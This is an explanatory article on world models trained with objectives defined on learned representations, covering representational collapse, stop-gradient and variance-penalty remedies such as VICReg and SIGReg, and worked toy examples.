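# Objectives defined on learned representations, and the coherent but inaccurate models they can produce

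## What it means to train on a learned representation

A world model is a learned program that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to actions. Robots, game-playing agents and driving systems use world models to test actions in simulation before carrying them out. Most world models compress each camera image into a shorter list of numbers, called the learned representation, and predict how those numbers will change. In many recent designs, the training objective is also defined on the representation. An optimizer adjusts the program until the representation it predicts for the next moment matches the one it computes when that moment arrives.

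An objective defined on a learned representation measures agreement between two outputs of the same system. The outside world affects the score only through the representation, so anything the representation leaves out has no effect. The system's outputs can agree closely with each other and still be wrong about its surroundings. The same can happen when developers reward a language model for consistent answers, or define an agent's goal in terms of its own internal variables. World models show the problem in its simplest mathematical form.

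### The parts of a world model

In Push-T, a common robotics test task, an agent pushes a block across a flat surface toward a target position while a camera records the scene. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a small world model that learns this task and several others from images alone.

The environment state sₜ is the true condition of the scene at step t: the positions and speeds of the block and the agent, and the block's orientation. The system has no direct access to this state and instead receives an observation xₜ, here a camera image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours holds 150,528 numbers. An encoder h turns the image into a much shorter vector, the latent zₜ = h(xₜ). Maes and colleagues use a neural network with about 5 million parameters as the encoder. A second network with about 10 million parameters, the dynamics model f, takes the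 latent and an action aₜ and predicts the next latent, f(zₜ, aₜ). In practice f receives a short history of latents, because a single image doesn't show how fast the block is moving. The encoder and the dynamics model together form the world model.

Repeatedly feeding f its own output produces a predicted future of any length. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls such an internal sequence a rollout and keeps the word trajectory for events in the real environment.

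The last part is the planner, a search procedure. It uses h to encode a goal image, such as a picture of the block in its target position. It then draws many random action sequences, computes a rollout for each, and scores each rollout by the squared distance between its final latent and the latent of the goal image. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones near them, and repeats. The agent carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, takes a new image, and plans again. The score depends only on the latents and doesn't include the physical distance between the block and its target.

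### Two training losses

The older way to train an encoder adds a decoder d, a network that tries to redraw the image from the latent. The reconstruction loss is

‖d(h(xₜ)) − xₜ‖²

The target, xₜ, comes from the camera, so training cannot change it. If the latent does not encode the block's angle, the decoder cannot draw the block at the right angle and the error stays high.

The latent prediction loss has no decoder:

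‖f(h(xₜ), aₜ) − h(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here h produces both the input to the prediction, on the left, and the target, on the right, so changing h changes both. Suppose h outputs the same vector c for every image, and f outputs c as well. The loss is then ‖c − c‖² = 0 in every environment, although the model has learned nothing. This is called collapse. Maes and colleagues, and Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, state that the latent prediction loss leads to collapse when used alone. Working systems add loss terms or training rules that usually prevent it.

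*VPFlow* (2026) reports a case in a system without such protection. On a task where the agent saw a cube through a camera, the latent prediction error fell to nearly zero, but the agent never reached the goal. A version with the same architecture, trained to predict value (an estimate of how close the agent is to success), did not collapse. Choosing between the two by next-latent error would have meant choosing the collapsed model.

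### The case for predicting latents

A reconstruction loss has a fixed target, so the encoder cannot lower the loss by making the target easier to predict. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) nevertheless proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts latents instead of reconstructing observations. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that the texture of a carpet, leaves moving in the wind and ripples on a pond are impossible to predict pixel by pixel over long periods, at least without "consuming enormous resources". An encoder can drop such details, so the dynamics model has only the rest to predict. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, argues that reconstruction can help where geometry matters but becomes a liability when a model of limited size uses its capacity on details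 irrelevant to action.

LeCun's 2022 design combines latent prediction with three other objectives. The target's latent should be easy to predict from the input's latent. The input's latent should carry as much information as possible about the input, and the target's latent as much as possible about the target. The predictor also receives an auxiliary variable for whatever the input does not determine, and this variable should carry as little information as possible.

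The auxiliary variable matters because something can be hard to predict and still be relevant. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) contrasts the cars around a driver, whose movements matter, with the leaves on roadside trees, which do not. Leaves are both unpredictable and irrelevant, so an encoder can drop them without harm. In another of LeCun's examples, a car approaches a fork in the road. An observer can't be sure which branch it will take, but the answer may matter a great deal. In LeCun's design, the auxiliary variable is 0 for the left branch and 1 for the right, and the predictor produces one future for each.

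Most actual systems lack this latent variable. According to Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, every earlier JEPA used a fixed signal in its place, one that is deterministic with respect to content, so the predictor outputs a single point estimate even when several outcomes are possible. Their version learns a distribution over the hidden content and can sample different completions from it. It works on hidden patches of still images and does not include actions.

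Several later results support LeCun's main argument. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim et al., 2025) solves linear versions of both approaches exactly, for data that mix useful features with irrelevant noise. Both approaches learn from artificially distorted copies of the data and discard the noise only if the distortions resemble it closely enough. Latent methods need less resemblance than reconstruction when the noise is large, but more when it is small, which makes reconstruction the safer choice in that case. The paper also tests deep networks on images with increasing corruption. From the mildest to the most severe level, the accuracy of a simple classifier on the learned features fell by an average of 25.1% for MAE, which reconstructs, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, which match latents.

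*Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) reports a similar pattern in agents. A world model without a pixel decoder matched Dreamer, an agent whose world model reconstructs images, in the ordinary setting, and did substantially better when distracting objects or natural video filled the background. Cui and colleagues offer a statistical explanation, based on a bound on planning error with one part that shrinks as the latent gains dimensions and another, due to limited data, that grows. Predicting the raw input is the extreme case, where the first part is zero and the second is at its largest. In their experiments, too, latent prediction held up better when observations contained unpredictable content.

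These experiments don't address the fork in the road. The experimenters deliberately added the corruption and the background video as irrelevant detail, so an encoder could only gain by dropping them. Every method also supplemented the latent prediction loss with some term or mechanism that kept the representations of different inputs apart.

### A lamp and a coin

A small environment shows what each loss rewards. It contains a lamp that cycles through four positions in a fixed order and a fair coin that is tossed at every step. The observation is a list of five numbers. The first four are a one-hot code for the lamp's position, and the fifth is the coin, 0 for tails and 1 for heads. There are no actions.

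If the encoder keeps all five numbers, the dynamics model can predict the lamp perfectly. Its best guess for the next toss under squared error is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the loss cannot go below 0.5² = 0.25. (No toss produces the value 0.5, which is the point estimate that Giakoumoglou and colleagues object to.) The best loss is 0 for an encoder that keeps only the lamp, and also for one that outputs a constant.

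Reconstruction error on the current observation ranks the encoders the other way. With all five numbers in the latent, the error is 0. With only the lamp, the decoder's best prediction for the coin is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25. With a constant latent, its best prediction for the lamp is 0.25 in each of the four slots, which gives an error of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and the coin's error brings the total to 1.00.

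| What the encoder keeps | Best latent prediction loss | Best loss, reconstructing the current observation | Best loss, predicting the next observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp and coin | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Lamp and coin, with the coin's number divided by ten | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Lamp only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Nothing (a constant) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column shows that using a camera observation as the target is not enough to make the encoder keep the coin. The current toss doesn't help predict the next one, so a decoder that predicts the next observation does equally well with or without it. Requiring the decoder to reconstruct the current observation does make the encoder keep the coin. A camera target also rules out the constant encoder, which has the same latent loss as the lamp-only encoder.

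In the second row, the encoder divides the coin's number by ten, so heads becomes 0.1 and the loss falls from 0.25 to 0.0025. The latent still determines the toss exactly, and a decoder can recover the original number by multiplying by ten. The loss is a hundred times smaller only because the units changed. If the encoder multiplies the coin's number by a, the best loss is 0.25a², which keeps falling as a shrinks. An optimizer can keep lowering the loss this way without losing any information until a reaches 0, when the latent no longer records the toss.

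*Social-JEPA* (2026) states the general result that when the latent prediction error is exactly zero, any invertible linear recoding of the latents, with a matching change to the dynamics model, keeps it at zero, so the loss does not determine the coordinates. In the coin's case some error remains, and a recoding stretches or shrinks it along with the latents. Latent losses from two models are therefore comparable only if something other than the loss keeps their latents at the same scale.

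Adding LeCun's auxiliary variable would change the first row. If the variable can be 0 or 1, the predictor has one output for heads and one for tails, and the better of the two matches exactly. The loss drops to 0 even though the latent still encodes the coin. However, the auxiliary variable carries one bit of information at every step, which the fourth requirement of the 2022 design penalizes.

Whether losing the coin matters depends on the task. An agent that has to reach for the lamp does just as well without it and has less to predict. But an agent that has to identify the current toss from its latent will be right half the time, no better than guessing, even though the latent prediction loss is 0 in both cases.

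### Coherent, accurate and faithful

The loss measures whether a model is coherent, but the user of the model needs it to be accurate. A model is coherent when its parts agree, for example when its predicted latents match the latents it later computes. It is accurate for a task when it keeps the variables of the environment that the task requires and predicts them correctly. The lamp-only model is perfectly coherent, and it is accurate for reaching the lamp but inaccurate for calling the coin. The constant model is equally coherent but inaccurate for both tasks.

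Accuracy in this sense depends on what the model is used for, a view Kim defends. On this view, keeping more information does not by itself make a latent better. A latent that supports good forecasts of future observations may lack a distinction that reward depends on, and one that is good enough for control may lack most of the information needed for a realistic picture.

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) instead defines a single standard for all tasks. It assumes that a fixed rule T determines the next state from the current state and action, sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ), and that the state determines the observation. The encoder may read the whole history of observations and actions. A world model is faithful if, after some fixed number of initial steps, two conditions hold on all trajectories.

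- Dynamics equivariance: f(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁. There are two routes from the present state to the next latent. One lets the environment take its step and then encodes the result; the other encodes first and then applies f. Both must arrive at the same point.
- State sufficiency: if the latents at two moments are equal, the environment states at those moments are equal too. Different states never share a latent.

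Dynamics equivariance requires exact coherence under the true dynamics on every trajectory. A constant encoder satisfies it but fails state sufficiency, because it gives every state the same latent. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore warn that high latent consistency is not enough on its own, because a collapsed model can also produce latents that are easy to predict. Conversely, an encoder that copies the state exactly satisfies state sufficiency, but if the dynamics model paired with it is wrong, the pair fails equivariance. None of the trained models that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider examined met both conditions.

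The standard applies only to deterministic environments. In the lamp-and-coin world, state sufficiency requires the latent to contain the current toss, and equivariance then requires f to output the next toss. No function can do that, because the toss is random, so no model of that world is faithful. A version for random environments would have to compare distributions of next latents. The standard is also stricter than most uses need. The position of every leaf is part of the environment state, so a faithful model of a road must encode the leaf positions that LeCun wants the encoder to drop.

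### How a coherent model can be inaccurate

A coherent model can omit a variable, as the lamp-only encoder omits the coin. Collapse is the extreme case, in which the representation omits every variable. One reason LeCun gives for uncertain predictions is that the representation lacks information needed for an accurate prediction.

A model can also keep every variable but distort the relations between them. Suppose an encoder writes the lamp's four positions as the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. The dynamics model sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 back to 1, the loss is 0, and the latent determines the position. This is a faithful model of the lamp alone, because both conditions still hold after any one-to-one renaming of the latents. But 2 and 1 are one unit apart, while the lamp takes three steps to get from 2 to 1, and 4 and 1 are three units apart, while the lamp takes one step to get from 4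 to 1. A planner that measures progress by the distance between latents would misjudge how far the lamp has to go in both cases.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, describe this fault in LeWorldModel. The model is trained to predict accurately over short ranges, but its planner relies on straight-line distance between latents over many steps. A rollout can end close to the goal in latent space by a shortcut that no real sequence of actions can follow in the time available. They retrained the model to predict several steps ahead and to estimate whether one latent can be reached from another within a given number of steps. Success improved on four of the five tasks they compared, rising from 52.8% to 83.6% on Wall, a navigation task. The retraining changed both the length of the training predictions and the geometry of the latents, so better distances may not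 account for the whole gain.

The remaining possibility is a model that is right about its training data and wrong elsewhere. Suppose the lamp has a switch that reverses its direction, and nobody pressed it while the training data were collected. The dynamics model fits the data perfectly, but its output for "switch pressed" can be anything, because it doesn't affect the loss. The model may well predict that the lamp moves from position 2 to position 3 when the real lamp would go back to 1. Kim treats it as a standard result of causal inference that data from passive observation can't determine what would happen under other actions without further assumptions or experiments. Maes and colleagues accept training data from clumsy or exploratory behaviour for LeWorldModel, but require the data to cover the environment's dynamics well enough.

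More data helps with some of these faults but not others. The first time somebody presses the switch, the predicted latent differs from the computed latent, and the latent prediction loss includes that error. The missing coin never affects the loss, because the lamp-only model has a loss of 0 on every sequence of tosses, including sequences absent from its training data. The wrong distances between lamp positions don't affect it either. Finding a missing variable requires a measurement from outside the model. Researchers can, for example, train a probe, which is a small separate model that predicts a known quantity from the frozen latents. A probe trained to predict the coin from the lamp-only encoder's latents would do no better than chance.

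## Collapse: when the encoder makes its own targets easy

A constant encoder brings the latent prediction loss to zero, the minimum for a squared distance, so collapse achieves the lowest possible loss in every environment. Small steps toward collapse also lower the loss. Shrinking all the latents of any world model, with a matching change to the dynamics model, reduces its loss unless that is already zero, just as shrinking the coin's number did in the lamp-and-coin example.

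In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) distinguish complete collapse of this kind from dimensional collapse, where the latents vary only within a low-dimensional subspace. For example, if the 192 numbers in a LeWorldModel latent all rose and fell together, the latent would still vary, but it would carry only one number's worth of information.

Many systems nevertheless train successfully with this loss. Some change how the optimizer follows the loss so that training doesn't reach the constant solution. Others add a loss term that penalizes a constant encoder.

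### Blocking one side of the gradient

An optimizer lowers a loss using its gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. The encoder affects the latent prediction loss through both the input to the prediction and the target. A stop-gradient treats the target as a constant when the gradient is computed, so the optimizer changes the encoder only to make the current latent a better basis for prediction, not to move the target toward the prediction. Many systems also compute the target with a target network, a second copy of the encoder whose parameters are a slow moving average of the original encoder's parameters.

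Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021) wrote in *VICReg* that these two devices were effective, but that it was not clearly understood why they avoid collapse. Maes and colleagues still call the theory limited, because the devices do not in general minimize any well-defined objective.

*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explains a simplified case. The environment has n states, and the agent follows a fixed rule for choosing actions, so a transition matrix M describes how states follow one another. Its entry in row x and column y is the probability that state y follows state x. The encoder is a table Φ with n rows and k columns, and row zₓ is the latent for state x. The dynamics model is a k × k matrix P that predicts zₓP as the next latent. The loss is the average of ‖zₓP − z_y‖² over transitions from x to y.

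During training, P is always the best predictor for the current table, and the table follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, with a stop-gradient on z_y. Keeping P optimal is an idealization, but Tang and colleagues point out that predictors are often much smaller networks than encoders and can learn faster.

Under these conditions, they prove, the matrix ΦᵀΦ never changes. The proof is short:

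1. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the predictions ΦP. Each row of G is proportional to the average prediction error in one state.
2. Because P is the best predictor, ΦᵀG = 0. This is the ordinary least-squares condition. If the remaining error still lined up with the latents, a different P would reduce it.
3. With the target fixed, the table affects the loss only through ΦP, so it changes at the rate dΦ/dt = −GPᵀ.
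4. Multiplying by Φᵀ gives Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) = −(ΦᵀG)Pᵀ = 0. The rate of change of ΦᵀΦ is this matrix plus its transpose, which is also 0.

Each column of Φ is a list of n values, one per state. The entries of ΦᵀΦ determine the lengths of the columns and the angles between them. These stay fixed during training, so the columns can only rotate together. They can't shrink to zero, and two columns that start out different can't become the same. Step 3 fails without the stop-gradient, because the table also changes the target, and step 2 fails if the predictor is poor.

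Tang and colleagues tested this on 100 random environments, with two initially perpendicular columns. The columns stayed nearly perpendicular when both conditions held, but began to align when the gradient could flow into the target or when noise corrupted the predictor. Larger learning rates made the alignment worse. Real training takes finite steps with an imperfect predictor, so the theorem describes a tendency in practical systems and doesn't guarantee that they avoid collapse.

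### What the theorem leaves unprotected

Tang and colleagues call ΦᵀΦ the covariance matrix of the representation, but unlike a true covariance, it is computed without subtracting the mean. A column with the same value in every state can therefore have nonzero length, even though it carries no information about the state.

Their second result adds three assumptions: M is symmetric, so a move from x to y is as likely as a move from y to x; all states are equally common; and the columns start as perpendicular vectors of length 1. The best predictor is then P = ΦᵀMΦ. The sum of the squared entries of P, which they call the trace objective, never decreases during training. It is largest when the columns are the k eigenvectors of M whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.

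An eigenvector of the transition matrix assigns one number to each state so that the expected next number is a fixed multiple, the eigenvalue, of the current one. Training therefore moves toward codes that are easy to predict one step ahead. The constant code is the easiest to predict because its value never changes. It is an eigenvector of every transition matrix, with eigenvalue 1, and no eigenvalue is larger in absolute value.

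The smallest example in the paper has two states, A and B, and the transition matrix

M = [[0.1, 0.9], [0.9, 0.1]]

so the system switches state 90% of the time. The eigenvalues are 1 and −0.8. Suppose the latent is a single number (k = 1). P is then also a single number, and the trace objective is P².

| Code | Value for A | Value for B | Best predictor P | Trace objective | Latent prediction loss |
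|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvector | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Other eigenvector | 0.707 | −0.707 | −0.8 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| A code between them | 0.998 | −0.056 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The code with the best score gives both states the same value, so it doesn't distinguish them. The other eigenvector does, but it has a loss of 0.18 because the system fails to switch 10% of the time and those failures are unpredictable.

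The starting point decides which code training reaches. Write the code as α times the top eigenvector plus β times the other, with α² + β² = 1. Then P = α² − 0.8β², which is zero when β² = 5/9. Training stalls at exactly that point, shown in the last row of the table, but moves away from it on either side. A start with a smaller β² ends at the constant code, and a start with a larger β² ends at the informative one. A code that starts in a random direction ends up constant about 54% of the time. (Tang and colleagues write that a start near the informative eigenvector ends at a stalling point. Their own theorem rules this out, since the trace objective would have to fall from 0.64 to 0.)

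They also analyse the opposite system, [[0.9, 0.1], [0.1, 0.9]], which usually stays in its current state. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.8, so P = α² + 0.8β² is always positive and learning never stalls between the eigenvectors. The informative code now has the lowest trace objective of any code, but every start that doesn't match it exactly ends at the constant code. The encoder collapses even though the stop-gradient is in place, the predictor is perfect, and ΦᵀΦ never changes.

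Longer latents are less prone to collapse. If all rows of the table were identical, ΦᵀΦ would have rank 1, and training can't change its rank. A table that starts with k independent columns therefore keeps at least k − 1 independent distinctions between states. With k = 2, A and B always have different latents in the two-state table.

The theorem guarantees how many distinctions the encoder keeps, but not which ones. For a fair coin, every entry of M is 0.5. The code that separates heads from tails has an eigenvalue of 0, so it adds nothing to the trace objective. The result about eigenvectors also depends on symmetry. Tang and colleagues construct a three-state system without symmetry in which the trace objective mostly stays at its starting value. Their remedy is to add a second table, trained to predict backward in time.

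### Penalties on the spread of the latents

An explicit penalty gives the constant encoder a high loss, whatever path the optimizer takes. VICReg, which Bardes and colleagues designed for images, trains an encoder to give two distorted copies of the same image similar latents. It adds two penalties, both computed over a batch, the group of examples that the optimizer processes together. For latents with d coordinates, the variance penalty is

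v = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, γ − √(Var(zʲ) + ε))

where zʲ is the list of values that coordinate j takes across the batch, γ = 1 is the target for its standard deviation, and ε = 0.0001 is a small constant for numerical stability. A coordinate pays nothing once its standard deviation reaches about 1. The square root matters. The gradient of the variance itself vanishes as the latents come together, so a penalty on the variance would lose its force just as collapse set in.

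A constant encoder has zero variance, so its variance penalty is γ − √ε = 0.99 for each of the two copies, or 49.5 in total with the weight of 25 that Bardes and colleagues use. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) generalizes this to world models with a variance penalty. No constant encoder is a global minimum if any available encoder has a lower total loss than the constant one incurs. This doesn't show that training will find the minimum.

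The variance penalty alone would still allow dimensional collapse. An encoder could copy one varying quantity into all d coordinates and give each a standard deviation of 1. The covariance penalty,

c = (1/d) Σ_{i≠j} C²ᵢⱼ

adds up the squared covariances between different coordinates. In the copying example every covariance is 1 or −1, so the penalty is d − 1. It is zero only when the coordinates are uncorrelated. PLDM, an earlier world model, builds on VICReg, but Maes and colleagues count seven terms in its training objective and describe its training as unstable.

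LeWorldModel replaces most of those terms with one, the Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization (SIGReg) that Balestriero and LeCun introduced in LeJEPA. SIGReg compares the latents in a batch with an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with variance 1 in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun chose this target because it minimizes the worst-case error of a predictor later trained on the latents for a task not known in advance.

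Testing the shape of a cloud in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so SIGReg tests many one-dimensional shadows of it. It draws random directions, projects the latents onto each, and applies the Epps–Pulley test to the resulting list of numbers. For N latents, the test statistic is

N ∫ |φ̂(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

where φ̂(t) is the average of e^(itu) over the projected values u, e^(−t²/2) is what that average would be for an exact Gaussian, and w is a weight that keeps the integral finite. SIGReg is the average of this statistic over the directions. If every possible projection is a standard Gaussian, a theorem by Cramér and Wold guarantees that the whole cloud is too. With the weight in Balestriero and LeCun's code, 256 latents that all equal zero score about 105, while 256 draws from a real Gaussian score about 1 on average.

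LeWorldModel's loss is the latent prediction loss plus 0.1 times SIGReg, computed with 1,024 directions. It uses no stop-gradient and no target network, so the optimizer can change the targets, and only SIGReg penalizes a constant encoder. Under further assumptions, SIGReg's Gaussian target distribution can also be used to prove that the latents recover the environment's true variables.

Balestriero and LeCun say that LeJEPA eliminates collapse by construction. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, show that this guarantee is weaker for batches of practical size. They searched for collapsed batches of 256 latents, each with 64 dimensions, that had a low SIGReg score. When they confined the latents to 48 dimensions, every batch passed as Gaussian and scored lower than batches drawn from a real Gaussian. When they confined the latents to 32 dimensions,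 90% of the batches still passed.

More random directions didn't help, but larger batches did. When a batch is confined to a subspace, the variance of its projections differs between directions, and SIGReg has to detect that difference against sampling noise. For a subspace with 48 of the 64 dimensions, Das and Chaudhari's formula gives 0.010 for the squared size of the difference. The squared size of the noise is 0.008 in a batch of 256 and 0.002 in a batch of 1,024.

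These batches came from a deliberate search, and they show dimensional rather than complete collapse. But Das and Chaudhari also found that, throughout training, the latents of LeJEPA encoders had an effective dimension much smaller than their full dimension. They don't consider all of this harmful, because in their analysis LeJEPA's loss for matching different views of an image works better when ambiguous images get shorter latents, which an exactly isotropic Gaussian doesn't permit.

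### Removing the regularizer

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests LeWorldModel without SIGReg as a control for its main study of planning with healthy models. On all four tasks, the encoder collapsed and planning got much worse, even though the error in predicting latents five steps ahead fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about 0.000002.

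| Task | Success with SIGReg | Success without SIGReg |
|---|---|---|
| PushT (push a block to a target) | 92% | 2% |
| TwoRoom (go through a door to a goal) | 88% | 40% |
| Reacher (move a two-joint arm) | 55.6% | 18% |
| Cube (move a cube with a robot arm) | 74% | 48% |

Min and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because the evaluations differ in size. Most figures come from a single run of 50 episodes, while the healthy Reacher figure comes from a later evaluation with five random seeds. If both Cube figures come from 50 episodes, their difference of 26 points is nearly three standard errors, and the other differences are larger. This leaves out variation between training runs, which a single run can't show. The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, but the exact sizes are uncertain.

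When all latents are nearly equal, all action sequences get nearly the same score, and the planner's choice is close to arbitrary. Some goals may be easy enough to reach with arbitrary actions, so the success rates of 40% and 48% need not mean that the collapsed latents still guide the planner.

Prediction error would again favour the collapsed version, here on every task. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) checks for collapse by testing how well a linear probe works on examples it hasn't seen, and rejects training loss as a measure. The paper also reports the effective rank of the latents, which measures how many dimensions they use and can reveal dimensional collapse without labels.

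### Tying latents to later states or to actions

VICReg and SIGReg constrain the overall spread of the latents, but not which differences between observations produce it. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) argues that such penalties can therefore miss cases where the encoder loses information about the dynamics while keeping other information. Other remedies give the encoder a task that it can't do without particular information.

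A contrastive loss asks the encoder to match related observations and tell them apart from unrelated ones. Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, uses such a loss, called Sense, as the encoder's entire training objective. Each example pairs an observation with a later one from the same trajectory. Given the first, the system must pick out the second from the later observations of all B pairs in the batch. Its choice depends on a directed distance between latents,

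d(x→y) = Σᵢ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ)

which can be small in one direction and large in the other. Candidates at a smaller distance get a higher probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct one.

A constant encoder puts every candidate at the same distance, so each gets probability 1/B and the loss is log B, the same as for a uniform random guess. Hu proves that the constant encoder is not a local minimum if some encoder places the correct later states closer than the average candidate, because a small step toward that encoder lowers the loss. An exactly constant encoder would still receive no gradient, but training starts from random parameters, and none of Hu's runs collapsed. Hu fits the dynamics model after training the encoder, so the prediction loss cannot change the encoder to make its targets easier to predict.

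Hu compared Sense with a target network, VICReg and LeWorldModel's method, using the same data and the same encoder and dynamics model architectures. VICReg and LeWorldModel's method used 25 to 32 of the 32 available dimensions and planned well when the goal was three steps away. When the goal was forty steps away, the three older methods failed in 38–52% of trials on a task with a cup that can tip over and in 41–76% on a task with a cliff, mostly by causing events that can't be undone. Sense's failure rate was near zero on both. These tasks suit a directed distance, because the available actions can tip a cup more easily than they can right it. Sense's advantage was smaller on TwoRoom, where nothing is irreversible. It reached the goal in 100% of episodes there, and LeWorldModel did in 91%.

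*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) adds a third network, an inverse dynamics model, which receives the latents before and after a step and predicts the action that the agent took. Its squared error, multiplied by a weight, is added to the latent prediction loss. The target in this term comes from the recorded data, so the encoder can't change it. A constant encoder gives the inverse model the same input every time, so the model's best prediction is the average action, with an error equal to the variance of the actions. Any lower error requires latents that carry information about what the agent did.

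This keeps the information but doesn't constrain the size of the latents. The inverse model can scale small latents back up, so shrinking them still lowers the prediction loss without raising the action error.

Ivashkov and colleagues tested the method on images of a dot that the agent moves in two dimensions. The latent had 64 dimensions, but two carried nearly all the variation, and the dot's positions formed an almost square grid in those two. VICReg would penalize the 62 unused dimensions, even though the dot's position requires only two. When the researchers added a second dot that moved at random, outside the agent's control, the latents still had only two significant dimensions, and the encoder discarded the second dot.

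Neither loss requires the encoder to record something that moves independently of the agent's actions, so the encoder can discard the second dot. This is useful if the dot is a distraction, but it would be a serious fault if the dot stood for a pedestrian the agent had to avoid.

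## Variables that go missing without collapse

The encoder that discarded the second dot had not collapsed, because its latents still tracked the first dot. An encoder can lose a variable this way and still satisfy every penalty on the spread of its latents.

Suppose a latent coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, as a variance penalty requires, and encodes a quantity whose successive values have correlation r. The best linear prediction of the next value is r times the current one, with an average squared error of 1 − r². This error is 0 for a background that never changes (r = 1), 0.19 for a quantity with r = 0.9, and 1 for a series of fair coin flips (r = 0). A dynamics model that also uses actions or earlier latents can predict moving objects with less error than this, but not with less than the zero error of the unchanging background. The loss is therefore lowest for an encoder that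 fills its coordinates with whatever changes least or is easiest to predict.

### A background that never changes

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, gave an early demonstration with images of a single moving dot. They placed random noise or small photographs behind the dot. The background changed either at every step or only between sequences of 17 images. After training each encoder on a million sequences, they trained a linear probe to read the dot's position.

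When the background changed at every step, JEPAs trained with VICReg or a contrastive loss located the dot well even without being retuned for stronger noise, while reconstruction needed retuning. When the background stayed fixed, both kinds of JEPA failed even when tuned separately for each noise level, but reconstruction worked with backgrounds up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

This failure can occur when the encoder copies some of the background pixels into the latent and the dynamics model outputs its input unchanged. The pixels are the same at the next step, so the prediction error is 0. If each pixel is an independent normal variable with a large enough spread, VICReg's variance penalty is 0, and so is its covariance penalty, apart from sampling error. The total loss is then as low as it can be, even though the latent contains no information about the dot. If the pixels have a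 standard deviation of 1, the latents also have exactly the Gaussian distribution that SIGReg tests for.

Sobal and colleagues suggest that a driving model trained on dash-cam video might likewise learn the patterns of the clouds and neglect the traffic.

### Spare dimensions do not help

A longer latent won't necessarily encode both the background and the dot, because one number can fill any number of coordinates. Let θ be an angle that stays fixed within a sequence and takes a random value in each new one, and let the coordinates be √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ and so on. Every coordinate has variance 1, no two are correlated, and the prediction error is 0. With 192 such coordinates, the latent gets a perfect VICReg score and has an effective rank of 192, even though it records only θ.

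In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) observed a similar failure in LeWorldModel on a version of the video game Pong. The game's state has six variables, not counting velocities, and the latent has 192 numbers. They used large nonlinear probes, which can find a variable even if the encoder stores it in a complicated form. An error of 1 in the table means the probe did no better than always guessing the average.

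| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with random weights | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned for Pong | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Inverse dynamics (Ivashkov and colleagues' method) | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

Before training, a probe could read information about the ball and the bats from the encoder, but training with default settings removed it. In a second game, where a dinosaur jumps over cacti, the probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps and returned to 1.0 by step 20,000, with no sign of this in the training loss.

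Tuning recovered most of the missing information in Pong but did not prevent the failure in two other games. In the dinosaur game, the error for the cactus was still 0.990 after tuning, and in a golf game the errors for the moving obstacles stayed at about 1.

The same bias affects planning. Karmann and colleagues replaced the plain backgrounds of four standard tasks with a wood texture that stayed fixed within each episode. LeWorldModel's success rate averaged 20.4% and was 4.0% on PushT, where Min and colleagues had measured 92% with the plain background. MotionJEPA averaged 81.8%. It subtracts each image from the next, encodes the difference with a second encoder, and trains a small network to predict that code from the two images' ordinary latents. A fixed background disappears in the subtraction, so it can't supply the variation that SIGReg requires in the code for the difference.

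In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure physical representation laziness, and found it mainly in fast-moving environments. In their simplest test, a white ball bounces by itself and the agent must move a red ball to a target without hitting the white one. They compared the distance between pairs of latents with the distance each ball had moved between the two images. For LeWorldModel, the rank correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red one. Its planner, which picks actions by latent distance, succeeded in 1.1% of episodes when the target was four steps away.

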